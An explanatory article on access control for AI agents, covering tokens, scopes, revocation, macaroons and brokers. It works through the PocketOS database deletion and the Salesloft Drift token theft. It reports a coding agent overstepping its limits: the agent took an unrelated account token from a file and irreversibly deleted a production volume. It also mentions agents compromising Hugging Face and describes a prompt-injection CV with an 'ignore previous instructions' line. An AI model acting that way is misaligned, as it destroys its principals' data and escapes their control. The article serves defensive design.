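# Access control for AI systems with broad permissions: how credentials, voice authentication and revocation fail

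## How access control works, and what an AI agent changes

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines which people and programs are allowed to read a file, send mail from an account, move money or unlock a door. It is decades older than AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as sending mail or calling a cloud service, and choose the steps themselves. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, similarly distinguishes agents, which act on decisions a model makes as they run, from ordinary software, which follows rules written beforehand.

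Companies now connect AI agents to mailboxes, phone lines, cloud accounts and building devices with the same passwords, keys and tokens that people and older programs use. The same help desks and account servers issue, reset and cancel these credentials. Because an agent with broad permissions depends on these authentication and recovery systems, many access control failures that involve no AI are still instructive.

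Suppose the director of a small firm has an AI agent as an office assistant, which reads her mail, places calls for her and opens the doors to visitors. A mail service, a phone service and a door controller carry out the work. Each of these systems must establish who is making a request (authentication) and decide what that requester may do (authorization). The requester is called a principal, and it can be a person, organisation or program. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls the principal "the unit of accountability" in a computer system.

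Authentication and authorization can fail separately. The door controller may correctly recognise the assistant but let it open a records room it should not have access to. Or the rule may be sound, allowing only the director to order the records room opened, while the identity check is so weak that anyone who sounds like her on the phone can pass it.

An AI agent complicates access control because it acts for someone else. South points out that a service has to authenticate the agent's software and the human user separately, and record which permissions the user meant to hand over. Passing on part of one's authority is called delegation. Many agents don't do this and instead act under the user's identity, so the mail log shows the director as the sender whether she or the assistant wrote the message. South calls this impersonation and wants it replaced with explicit delegation, where the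 agent is visible as a separate party acting on the user's behalf.

### Credentials, tokens and their limits

A credential is anything that proves identity or permission to a system. The crudest way to equip the assistant would be to give it the director's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists the problems with sharing a password this way. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gains far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit that access to certain data or a certain period. To shut out one application, she must change the password, which also shuts out every other application that uses it.

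OAuth, the family of standards that draft belongs to, replaces the password with an access token, which is a string of characters that an authorization server issues to the application once the owner has approved. Most of these are bearer tokens, which work like cinema tickets. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that every holder can use in the same ways, without proving possession of a secret key. If a thief copies the assistant's mail token, the mail service cannot tell the thief from the assistant from the token alone.

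A token is safer than a password because its issuer can limit what it permits and how long it works. Its scope is the set of operations and resources it permits. The assistant's mail token might allow it to read the inbox but not delete from it, and its door token might open only the street door. Expiry is when the token stops working automatically. Jones and Hardt require a limited lifetime and advise one hour or less, since a leaked token then does less harm. Revocation means withdrawing a token before it expires. If the director loses confidence in the assistant ten minutes after it received an hour-long token, expiry alone leaves fifty minutes of access. Revocation can end that access at once, provided that every service accepting the token has been notified. The standard specifies one error for an expired or revoked token and another, "insufficient scope", for a valid token whose scope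 doesn't cover the request.

The people who run an authorization server decide how narrow its scopes are; Jones and Hardt note that no central registry of scope values exists. Zhou and Zhang's survey of recent research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), shows how a restriction can be lost between the policy and the credential. In their example, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records the content and recipient correctly in its policy and then issues the agent a credential that reads "may send mail". The mail service can verify that the credential is genuine, but the credential does not contain the restrictions, so the service would also deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang therefore require that the approved policy allow every effect that the credentials and checks allow. If the checks instead block something the policy permits,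 the agent cannot do some useful work, but it stays within the limits the user set.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two principles govern how narrow such limits should be and how often to check them. Both appear in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974), which describes a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that let many users share one computer. Under least privilege, every program and every privileged user should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from accidents and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. For example, an assistant that only looks up appointments in the director's mail doesn't need permission to delete it.

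Complete mediation is the principle that a system checks every protected operation. Saltzer's wording is "Check every access to every object for current authority", and the name comes from a list of eight principles that he and Schroeder published a year later. The word "current" matters because systems often save time by reusing earlier decisions, which may be out of date. Saltzer warned that designers of such systems must work out how a change of authority will update the stored decisions. If a door controller stores the morning's approvals and checks nothing else, it will keep opening the street door all afternoon for an assistant whose permission the director withdrew at noon.

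A system can fully implement complete mediation, and come close to least privilege, and still let the wrong person get what they want. The checks establish that a program holds a permission, but not for whom the program is using it.

### The confused deputy

The standard illustration comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short essay which Hardy calls a "nearly true story", set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file in its own directory, SYSX, and gave it a permission called "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

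The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The write to the billing file passed the operating system's check because the system checked only the compiler's permissions, not the customer's. The compiler was allowed to write to the file, though the customer was not. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the licence granted by the staff, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority for them.

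The obvious fixes work poorly. Barring the compiler from writing to SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to put output there, and barring it only from the billing file would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The staff added a system call that let the compiler declare which of two authorities it was acting under, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy proposes capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and prove the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply. Hardy worked for a company whose operating system was built on capabilities, which may have influenced his claim that they are the necessary foundation of a system, but his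 account of the problem holds even if one rejects that claim.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system reads, which the system follows as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, someone with no access to the system has controlled what it does.

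The article's title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. They can't do the same with a language model, because it receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by marking the untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight. David C doubts that any such measure will ever remove the vulnerability completely, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

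The office assistant is vulnerable to the fault Hardy described. Suppose a stranger sends the director a message asking for last month's invoices to be forwarded to an outside address. The stranger has no rights over her mailbox, but the assistant does. If the assistant treats the request as an instruction, the mail service finds a valid token with sufficient scope and sends the invoices. Tymshare could at least give its compiler a way to declare which authority it was using. But the assistant receives the director's wishes and the stranger's text mixed together, and the component that would have to tell them apart is the one being attacked.

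David C therefore advises designers to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and that the attacker could then do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. Protection then has to come from ordinary code outside the model that limits what the agent can do. He cites a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant reading an email from a stranger could then do only what the stranger could do. This would prevent the theft of the invoices, but it would also block much legitimate work, since an assistant that arranges visits has to read what visitors write and then act on some of it.

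### Three reasons why agents strain access control

In a conventional system, programmers decide in advance which components call which, and they keep that logic separate from untrusted data. An agent decides its steps as it runs, based on text that mixes instructions with observations. Zhou and Zhang derive three difficulties from this difference.

**The plan is incomplete when the user grants authority.** The director asks the assistant to arrange Thursday's visit by the auditors. Whether that will take a look at an old contract, or a call to the building's manager, becomes clear only along the way. A narrow grant may leave the assistant stuck, and a generous one gives up least privilege at the outset. The choice of plan also changes what counts as necessary. In the survey's example, an agent can prepare a report from approved records on the user's own machines, or fetch a larger dataset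 and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be indispensable to that plan, although the task never required it. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first, among the plans that would do the job well enough, for a plan π that satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G,

where A(π) is the set of permissions that the plan needs and G the set that the user has already granted. If the search finds none, the agent can ask for a specific extension or propose a more modest result. Saltzer's phrase about the privilege "necessary to complete the job" fits most easily a program whose way of doing the job is already settled.

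**Information can influence a decision without granting authority.** The auditors' message may tell the assistant when they will arrive, but it cannot entitle them to enter the records room. A relevance filter would pass both the arrival time and a claim to access, since both bear on the task. Restricting the form of an answer does not help either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow in which a source can reply only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The reply carries almost no information, yet it can send confidential data out of the organisation. The system therefore has to check whether that source has the authority to approve a release, which means tracking where each piece of information came from and which decisions its source may settle. This is less restrictive than the rule that Willison and Bista discussed, because the agent may still use what strangers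 tell it, but it is harder to build, because the system has to keep the record of sources intact through every summary the agent writes.

**Delegated or delayed work can outlast its approval.** An agent may pass part of a task to a second agent, which carries on after the first has changed its plan. Separate permissions can also add up to more than the user agreed to. If two purchasing agents each have permission to buy the same single item, the firm may end up with two. South notes that long tasks may outlast their initial tokens, so the system has to renew the tokens. Renewing them unattended for days removes much of the protection that a one-hour limit was meant to provide.

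Revoking a permission stops only part of such work. If the director withdraws the assistant's access to her mail, it cannot read any more messages, but the notes it has already taken need separate controls. A call that the phone service has accepted goes ahead unless the service cancels it, and changing permissions does not remove a sent message from the recipient's inbox. If a service does not respond to a request in time, revoking the permission prevents a second attempt, but only the service's records can show whether the first one succeeded.

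## PocketOS, 2026: a token that could do more than its owner knew

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live production database with a single request to the hosting company Railway. Neither company reports an attacker or an injected prompt. The agent used a valid token, and Railway's servers carried out the deletion because the token permitted it.

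Almost all the evidence comes from two interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, when he was angry and still unsure whether he would get the data back. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is a blog post Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote after the recovery. The two men agree on the sequence of events but differ over what Railway's tokens and backups could do.

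### The deletion

The agent was built into Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch, which he doesn't describe further. The agent chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the disk where a hosted program keeps its data. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

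Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which people reach a service. He did not know that it also authorised every other operation in Railway's API (the interface through which programs send Railway commands), including one called volumeDelete. The agent sent a volumeDelete request with the identifier of a production volume, and the API deleted the volume at once, without requiring confirmation. Crane writes that all this took nine seconds. The volume's backups were deleted too, and the newest copy he could find was three months old.

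Abdelwahab confirms that the token was long-lived, was stored on the user's machine, and had account scope, the broadest that Railway issues. The API treated the agent's request the same way it would have treated one from a deployment script.

Crane also claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed. An account token gives access to everything the customer owns, a workspace token to one team's area, and a project token to one project or a single environment within it. A fourth option, OAuth, gives outside applications the specific permissions a user approves. Crane therefore overstated his case, but he was partly right. The first three kinds limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab mentions no limit on which operations it can perform there. If Crane had made a project token for his production domains, it could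 apparently still have deleted the production volume.

Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path led to too much access. Railway (2026) had described a similar problem three months earlier, when it announced its OAuth login in January. It said customers created a token by hand, pasted it into another service and had to hope they had set its permissions correctly.

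Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The reply, which he calls a confession and presents as the agent's testimony, listed the safety rules the agent had broken and said it had guessed that a deletion in staging would affect only staging. This is a poor guide to motive, because a language model asked to explain its actions generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which here included the deletion. The explanation may be correct, but neither account offers a way to check it. The rule it quoted against destructive commands the user had not requested can be checked, and Crane says it matches both Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. The agent therefore probably had such a rule in its context when it deleted the volume.

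### From lost data to recovered data

On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Techzine reported around then that the last few months of data could not be fully recovered.

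That report is out of date. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it. PocketOS had an outage of about three days and had to do a great deal of emergency work, but no one has reported any permanent data loss.

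Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data, whether or not the customer has configured any. He adds that the agent's request also deleted the records of PocketOS's ordinary backups, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard. He does not specify which copies Railway used. Crane says the backups were on the same volume as the data, and Railway had warned in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Either way, one request removed the database and every recent copy that the customer could reach.

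PocketOS could not have counted on recovering its data. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes another customer making the same API call eleven days earlier. Two volumes were in conflict, and the customer deleted the one that held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Volumes deleted through the dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the API bypassed that safeguard. The thread ends with no sign that the data was recovered.

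### The missing checks

The table takes each check separately and assumes that everything else stayed as it was on 24 April.

| Check | State on the day | Effect if this check alone had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | Apparently present; the agent did not follow them | Prevention, but only for as long as the model obeys |
| Credentials kept where the agent cannot read them | The token was in an ordinary file | Prevention |
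| A token limited to domain operations | The token covered the whole account | Prevention: the API refuses the request |
| An agent confined to staging | The token it found worked in production | Prevention |
| Approval by a person, through a channel the agent cannot use | None | Prevention, if the person notices which volume it is |
| Delayed deletion | In the dashboard, but not in the API | The loss becomes reversible |
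| A recent backup that the same token cannot delete | Railway had one; PocketOS's own was three months old | The outage still happens, but the data survives |

The domain-only token is the strongest of these because nobody has to be alert for it to work. Approval protects less than it appears to. Crane proposes that customers have to type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. Typing the name would hardly slow an agent down, since it can send a name as easily as an identifier. A text message would involve a person, but the customer who lost a volume on 13 April meant to delete one and picked the wrong one, and would probably have answered yes to "Are you sure?" A useful prompt would show that the volume belongs to production and that a running service depends on it.

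### Was the model at fault, or the permissions?

Nobody asked the agent to delete anything. It went outside its task to find a credential, guessed what an irreversible command would do, and ran it. Abdelwahab emphasizes the agent's behavior, an explanation his employer has reason to prefer. He argues that agents act on an interpretation of the task that can drift, often do not distinguish production from staging, and tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help.

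Crane mostly blames the two vendors, but he too has an interest in where the blame falls, since his company had left the token in a file and had no recent backup of its own. He anticipates the objection that he should have used a better model. PocketOS was running Anthropic's flagship model at the time, with explicit safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands. It is unknown why the guardrails did not stop this one, because Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

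One can test the two explanations by changing only the agent or only the token. The case of 13 April shows that a human with the same permissions can still destroy the wrong volume with the same call. If the token had covered only domains, the API would have refused the agent's request, whatever the agent was trying to do. A better model would have made the deletion less likely, but a narrower token, which Railway and PocketOS could have arranged themselves, would have made it impossible by this route.

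The agent's behaviour was also at fault. The customer on 13 April at least meant to delete a volume and was entitled to. The agent took a credential that nobody had given it for the job, and an agent that does this is dangerous even in a company with well-managed permissions, because it needs to find only one forgotten token. Its behaviour explains why it made the attempt, and its permissions determined how much damage it could do. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, similarly calls the incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent*. He sells access control, but the comparison above supports his view. OpenAI models acting as agents went much further beyond their authority in mid-2026, when they compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The head of the security company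 CrowdStrike discusses that attack in CRN's *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026).

### Fitting the scope to the task

The simplest fix is a token limited to the operations the job needs. Crane's job needed only to add and remove domains on one project. The service has to offer tokens with that scope, and the page where people create tokens has to guide them to it.

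Fixed scopes suit agents less well than they suit a job like Crane's, which never changes. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it, while an agent can come up with actions nobody listed beforehand.

Several research systems therefore let a model choose the scope for each task. Zhou and Zhang describe one, by El Helou and colleagues, that issues tokens with the permissions closest in meaning to the task description. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for groups of cooperating agents, also treats the choice as a search problem. It avoids having a large language model read the whole list of permissions, on the grounds that this is slow and expensive, and unreliable when the list is long.

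The same paper concedes that no method can derive perfectly minimal privileges from arbitrary requests, because no finite list of permissions captures everything people may ask for in ordinary language. Closeness in meaning is also a doubtful measure of which permissions a request needs. "Fix the storage credentials in staging" is close in meaning to a permission for managing storage volumes, which may well include deleting them. MiniScope, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. If the plan contains a needless deletion, the selected permissions will include the right to delete. A model can therefore propose which permissions to grant, but something other than the model has to set the upper limit.

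### Macaroons: tokens that the holder can only weaken

In ordinary OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token's scope, and it does so when it issues the token, according to *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents. Someone who holds a broad token and wants to give an agent a narrow one has to go back to the server. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed a credential that any holder can restrict without contacting anyone, and that no holder can widen again.

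Macaroons rely on HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short tag. It is infeasible to forge a tag without the key, or to recover the key from a tag. A macaroon begins with a random identifier, which the service tags using a root key that it never discloses. Each restriction, called a caveat, is then tagged using the previous tag as the key.

Suppose that Railway's API had accepted macaroons and that K was Railway's root key. Crane could have prepared his domain token like this:

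| Message added | New tag | What the macaroon now permits |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) | Everything in the account |
| "project = rentals" | t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "project = rentals") | Everything in one project |
| "operation = add domain or remove domain" | t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "operation = …") | Domain changes in that project |
| "time ≤ 18:00 on 24 April" | t₃ = HMAC(t₂, "time ≤ …") | The same, until six o'clock |

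Railway computes t₀ and gives it to Crane, who can compute the other three tags on his own computer. The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the three caveats in readable form and the last tag, t₃, but none of the earlier tags.

When a request arrives, Railway starts from K, recomputes the four tags in order and compares the last one with t₃. A match proves that nobody has removed or altered a caveat. Railway then checks the request against every caveat. A volumeDelete request fails the caveat about operations.

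To remove the time limit, an agent would need t₂, and to remove the limit on operations as well, it would need t₁. It has only t₃, and it cannot compute the earlier tags from that because the function is one-way. It could add a caveat, such as "operation = volumeDelete", and compute a valid tag for it. But a request must satisfy every caveat, and no operation is both a domain change and a volume deletion, so the new macaroon would permit nothing.

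The same mechanism allows delegation. In one of Birgisson and colleagues' examples, an online forum holds a macaroon for blocks 100 to 500 of a storage service. It gives a user a derived macaroon that works only for block 235, from one network address and for a limited time. An agent could give a helper agent a restricted macaroon in the same way. A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party, such as a service that records human approvals. A macaroon that permits deletion could then be unusable until a person has agreed.

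None of this would have helped PocketOS if Crane had left the first macaroon, the one with t₀, in the file. He believed his token was already narrow, so he had no reason to add caveats. The command that creates a domain token would have had to add them for him. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can do whatever its caveats allow. Only the service that holds the root key can verify a macaroon, and Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a clear disadvantage compared with public-key credentials.

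*AIP* also objects that caveats are too simple for time limits, spending limits and restrictions on a tool's parameters. That seems wrong for time limits and parameter restrictions, since Birgisson and colleagues expect nearly every macaroon to carry a time caveat and many to restrict the arguments of a request. Spending limits are a real difficulty, because a caveat can cap one purchase at 100 dollars but the macaroon keeps no count of earlier purchases, so the service must do so. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies another gap. Caveats show what authority remains at the end of a chain, and the paper proposes also keeping an explicit record of who delegated to whom, so that rules can refer to it.

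### A broker that keeps the credentials

The agent at PocketOS could misuse the token because it could read it. A credential broker removes that possibility by storing the credentials in a separate program that takes requests from the agent. If a request is allowed, the broker sends it to the service with the credential attached and returns only the result to the agent. For Crane's domains, a broker would have let the agent perform two operations without giving it the token.

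Zhou and Zhang describe two research designs of this kind. MiniScope forwards an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a reusable credential. SUDP goes further and ties the user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. The program holding the credentials checks that the approval is valid and then performs the matching operation itself, so approval for one deletion cannot be used for another.

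Railway sells something similar. Its server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools, lets customers sign in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects an agent may access. Abdelwahab notes that the server leaves no tokens on disk, issues short-lived ones and offers a fixed set of tools. He concludes that an agent cannot go rogue, but if one of those tools deletes volumes, an agent can still use it on the wrong volume. In his post, Crane had attacked the same server for relying on the authorization model that had just failed him.

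A broker is also prone to Hardy's confused deputy problem. It holds powerful credentials and acts on requests from a less trusted party, so a flaw in its checks exposes them all. It also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Even with a flawless broker at PocketOS, the agent could still have found the old token and called the API directly. The company would have had to find and cancel such tokens first.

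### A separate identity for the agent

Railway's API could not distinguish the agent's request from one made by a script, a colleague or Crane himself, because the token identified only Crane's account. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point tells ITPro that an agent needs its own account, with minimal permissions and its own audit trail.

An on-behalf-of token puts this into practice by naming two parties, the user whose authority is in use and the agent that is using it. South's case for replacing impersonation with delegation asks for exactly this distinction. Once a service can see both names, it can apply rules to both. Ibrahim and Li require it to check every action against the agent's own identity and against the authority that the user has delegated to it. In symbols, the agent may perform only operations in

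U ∩ A ∩ D,

where U is what the user may do, A is what the organisation lets this agent do for anyone, and D is what the user has delegated for the present task. Crane was entitled to delete his production volume, so U contained that operation. If PocketOS had registered the coding agent for staging only, A would not have contained it, and Railway would have refused the request even if Crane had carelessly delegated everything he had. The log would also have recorded that an agent made the attempt, and for whom.

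Chains of agents complicate this. In Ibrahim and Li's example, a coding agent working for a developer hands part of the job to a ticketing agent, and ordinary OAuth would need several nested tokens. *AIP* argues that exchanging tokens loses the record of the original chain, although that depends on what the server writes into the new token. Ibrahim and Li propose keeping the delegations in a central graph instead, which the service checks at each request. Authority has to shrink at every step, and a delegation can carry conditions. For example, an email agent might be allowed to read a mailbox only from inside the company network. They support the design with proofs and with speed measurements on large synthetic models, so it is still unclear how well it would contain a real agent.

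Giving an agent its own identity does not stop it from using someone else's credentials. The PocketOS agent could have used the token from the file instead of its own staging token, and a service that accepts bearer tokens would have attributed the request to Crane. Separate identities therefore work only if the company also removes stray credentials or uses services that require the sender to prove that a token belongs to it.

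### Deletion that can be undone

Railway's first fix changed how deletion worked and left the tokens as they were. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, Railway announced that volumes deleted through the API would be recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through the dashboard already were. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups, and that it will reconsider how it presents the choice of token.

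This modest change is a very good one because it works whether the mistake comes from an agent, a script or a tired engineer, without anyone having to predict it. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. Under the new rule, Crane could have restored the volume himself that afternoon, and the customer of 13 April would have got the data back too.

The grace period helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is permanently lost by Sunday afternoon, and a small firm may not check a rarely used volume before Monday. The grace period also applies only to the deletion of a whole volume, so it does not protect against an agent with database access emptying the tables. In August 2026 Railway was still warning customers that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and it recommended logical dumps, which export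 the contents of a database to a separate file. PocketOS would have needed to store such a file where the account token could not be used to access it. A grace period also cannot reverse actions such as sending an email or leaking a document.

### Why an agent must not edit its own policy

The rule that the PocketOS agent broke was text in its instructions. Crane rightly concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the token system and the API should enforce them instead. But this achieves little if the agent can change the rules there.

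Under the condition stated earlier, an agent should look for a plan whose required permissions A(π) lie within the granted set G. An agent with permission to edit G can make any plan meet this condition by enlarging G, and it need not be malicious to do so. At PocketOS the agent treated a credential mismatch as an obstacle and removed it, and it would treat a refusal from the policy the same way. Prompt injection adds to the risk, because a stranger who can steer the agent could then rewrite the limits meant to contain the damage.

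Text the agent reads may guide its choices within the grant, but only somebody with authority over the grant can expand it. Progent, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, requires approval for every expansion of its policy. Narrowing a grant is less risky, and macaroons allow it without approval.

People who were constantly asked for approval would tire and start approving everything. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first, so that the agent can find out what it needs and then make one specific request. They would also let one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision. A manager can also authorise changes in advance, for example by letting the agent follow new items on a task list within a bounded set of actions.

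Usually, more than the policy itself needs protection. An agent that can create tokens can issue itself a broader one. If it can change the settings for backups or the grace period, it can make a reversible deletion permanent. An agent with permission to edit a code repository can also change any project rules stored there. All of these should be controlled through an account whose credentials are never on the machine where the agent runs. At PocketOS, a file on that machine contained a token with access to the whole account.

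## Salesloft Drift, 2025: stolen tokens and revocation across many organisations

The PocketOS agent used one company's token, which it found in a file. In August 2025 a thief used tokens belonging to hundreds of companies, all taken from Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Salesloft's product Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website. Drift connects to the company's other systems, including Salesforce, where firms keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. The thief used the tokens for those connections to read and export the records.

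No one reports that the thief tricked the chat agent or that the agent did anything wrong. The theft would have worked as well against an ordinary program that held the same tokens. The theft matters for AI agents because an agent that works across many services needs a credential for each, and someone has to store those credentials.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

The intrusion began in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. According to notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the thief had access to the account from March to June 2025, downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user. The thief then got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to its customers' systems. These findings come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired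 to investigate.

It is still unclear how the intruder got from GitHub to AWS. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained this, or why the tokens were in the AWS environment. Mandiant's closing summary says the intruder used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and copied some from environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. If those secrets included an AWS key, that would explain the move to AWS, but Salesloft doesn't say whether they did.

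Google's advisory on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the exports from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief copied large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched the copies for more credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues think the main purpose was to find these credentials. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

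The breach probably had somewhere between 22 and 700 victims. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though some of these may have lost nothing. Salesforce at first spoke of a small number of customers. By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News, but that count leaves out any victim that kept quiet.

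### Why the password and the second factor did not help

An administrator connects Drift to Salesforce once, by logging in with her password and a second factor, such as a code from her phone, and approving the connection. Salesforce then issues tokens to Drift. Drift presents a token with each request, and Salesforce does not require the password or code again, because Drift also works when the administrator is not there to enter them.

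The thief used stolen tokens and did not need to log in. Because they were bearer tokens, Salesforce treated anyone who presented them as Drift. Strong passwords and a second factor on every customer account would have made no difference. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* state that the incident did not result from a flaw in the core platform. This is fair but limited, since Salesforce's servers did what a valid token permitted, as Railway's had at PocketOS.

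In an older notice about thefts from Snowflake customers, Salesloft explained that the attackers had used stolen passwords on accounts with no second factor, and that its own staff's accounts required one. A second factor is a good defence against a stolen password, but it does not protect the tokens that a service issues after login.

Customers might have blocked the thief by restricting where requests could come from. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of network addresses, and that they should investigate any successful connection from elsewhere. Many of the thief's requests came through Tor, a network that conceals the sender's address, and Salesforce would have refused them if the customer had restricted the Drift connection to the listed addresses. But the thief had also been inside Drift's own cloud environment and might have found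 a way to send requests from there.

### One store, hundreds of customers

Drift held a token for each Salesforce customer that had connected it, and stored these tokens where one intruder could take them together. The thief therefore did not have to break the separation Salesforce keeps between its customers' data. Getting into the same companies through their own logins would have taken hundreds of successful attacks.

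A company's losses therefore depended on which systems it had connected to Drift, rather than on the quality of its own logins. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce, which greatly reduced its risk. Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had shut down its Drift account and all the associated connections in April. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that the thief could have reached one of its mailboxes through Drift Email, which connects to a company's mail.

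It was also hard to establish which credentials were at risk. Salesloft at first told customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that on 9 August the thief had also used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

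| Credential that Drift held | First known misuse | Who could cancel it | When they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth tokens for Salesforce | 8 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | 20 August |
| OAuth tokens for Drift Email in Google Workspace | 9 August | Google | After confirming the misuse on 28 August |
| API keys that customers had pasted into Drift | None reported | Each customer, at each outside service | No common date |

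The API keys were the hardest to deal with because Salesloft could not cancel them itself. It had to ask every customer to check their list of connections and revoke each key at the outside service.

The table omits the passwords and keys that the thief found in the exported records, because Drift never held them. Revoking a Drift token does not disable an AWS key that someone put in a support request, so Larsen and colleagues told the affected companies to search their Salesforce data for secrets and replace every one they found. Narrower scopes on Drift's tokens could have kept the thief from reaching some of those records.

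### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Drift held refresh tokens as well as the access tokens it sent with its requests to Salesforce. A refresh token usually lasts longer than an access token, and the application sends it only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token. This lets an application keep working for months without a new login, even though each access token soon expires.

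*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) compares the two ways a service can check an access token it receives, because the choice determines how quickly anyone can withdraw the token.

**The service can check the token locally.** The issuer writes the user, the scope and the expiry time into the token and adds a digital signature. The service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer again. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But revoking the token does not change it, so its signature stays valid. Unless the service is notified of the revocation some other way, it will accept the token until it expires.

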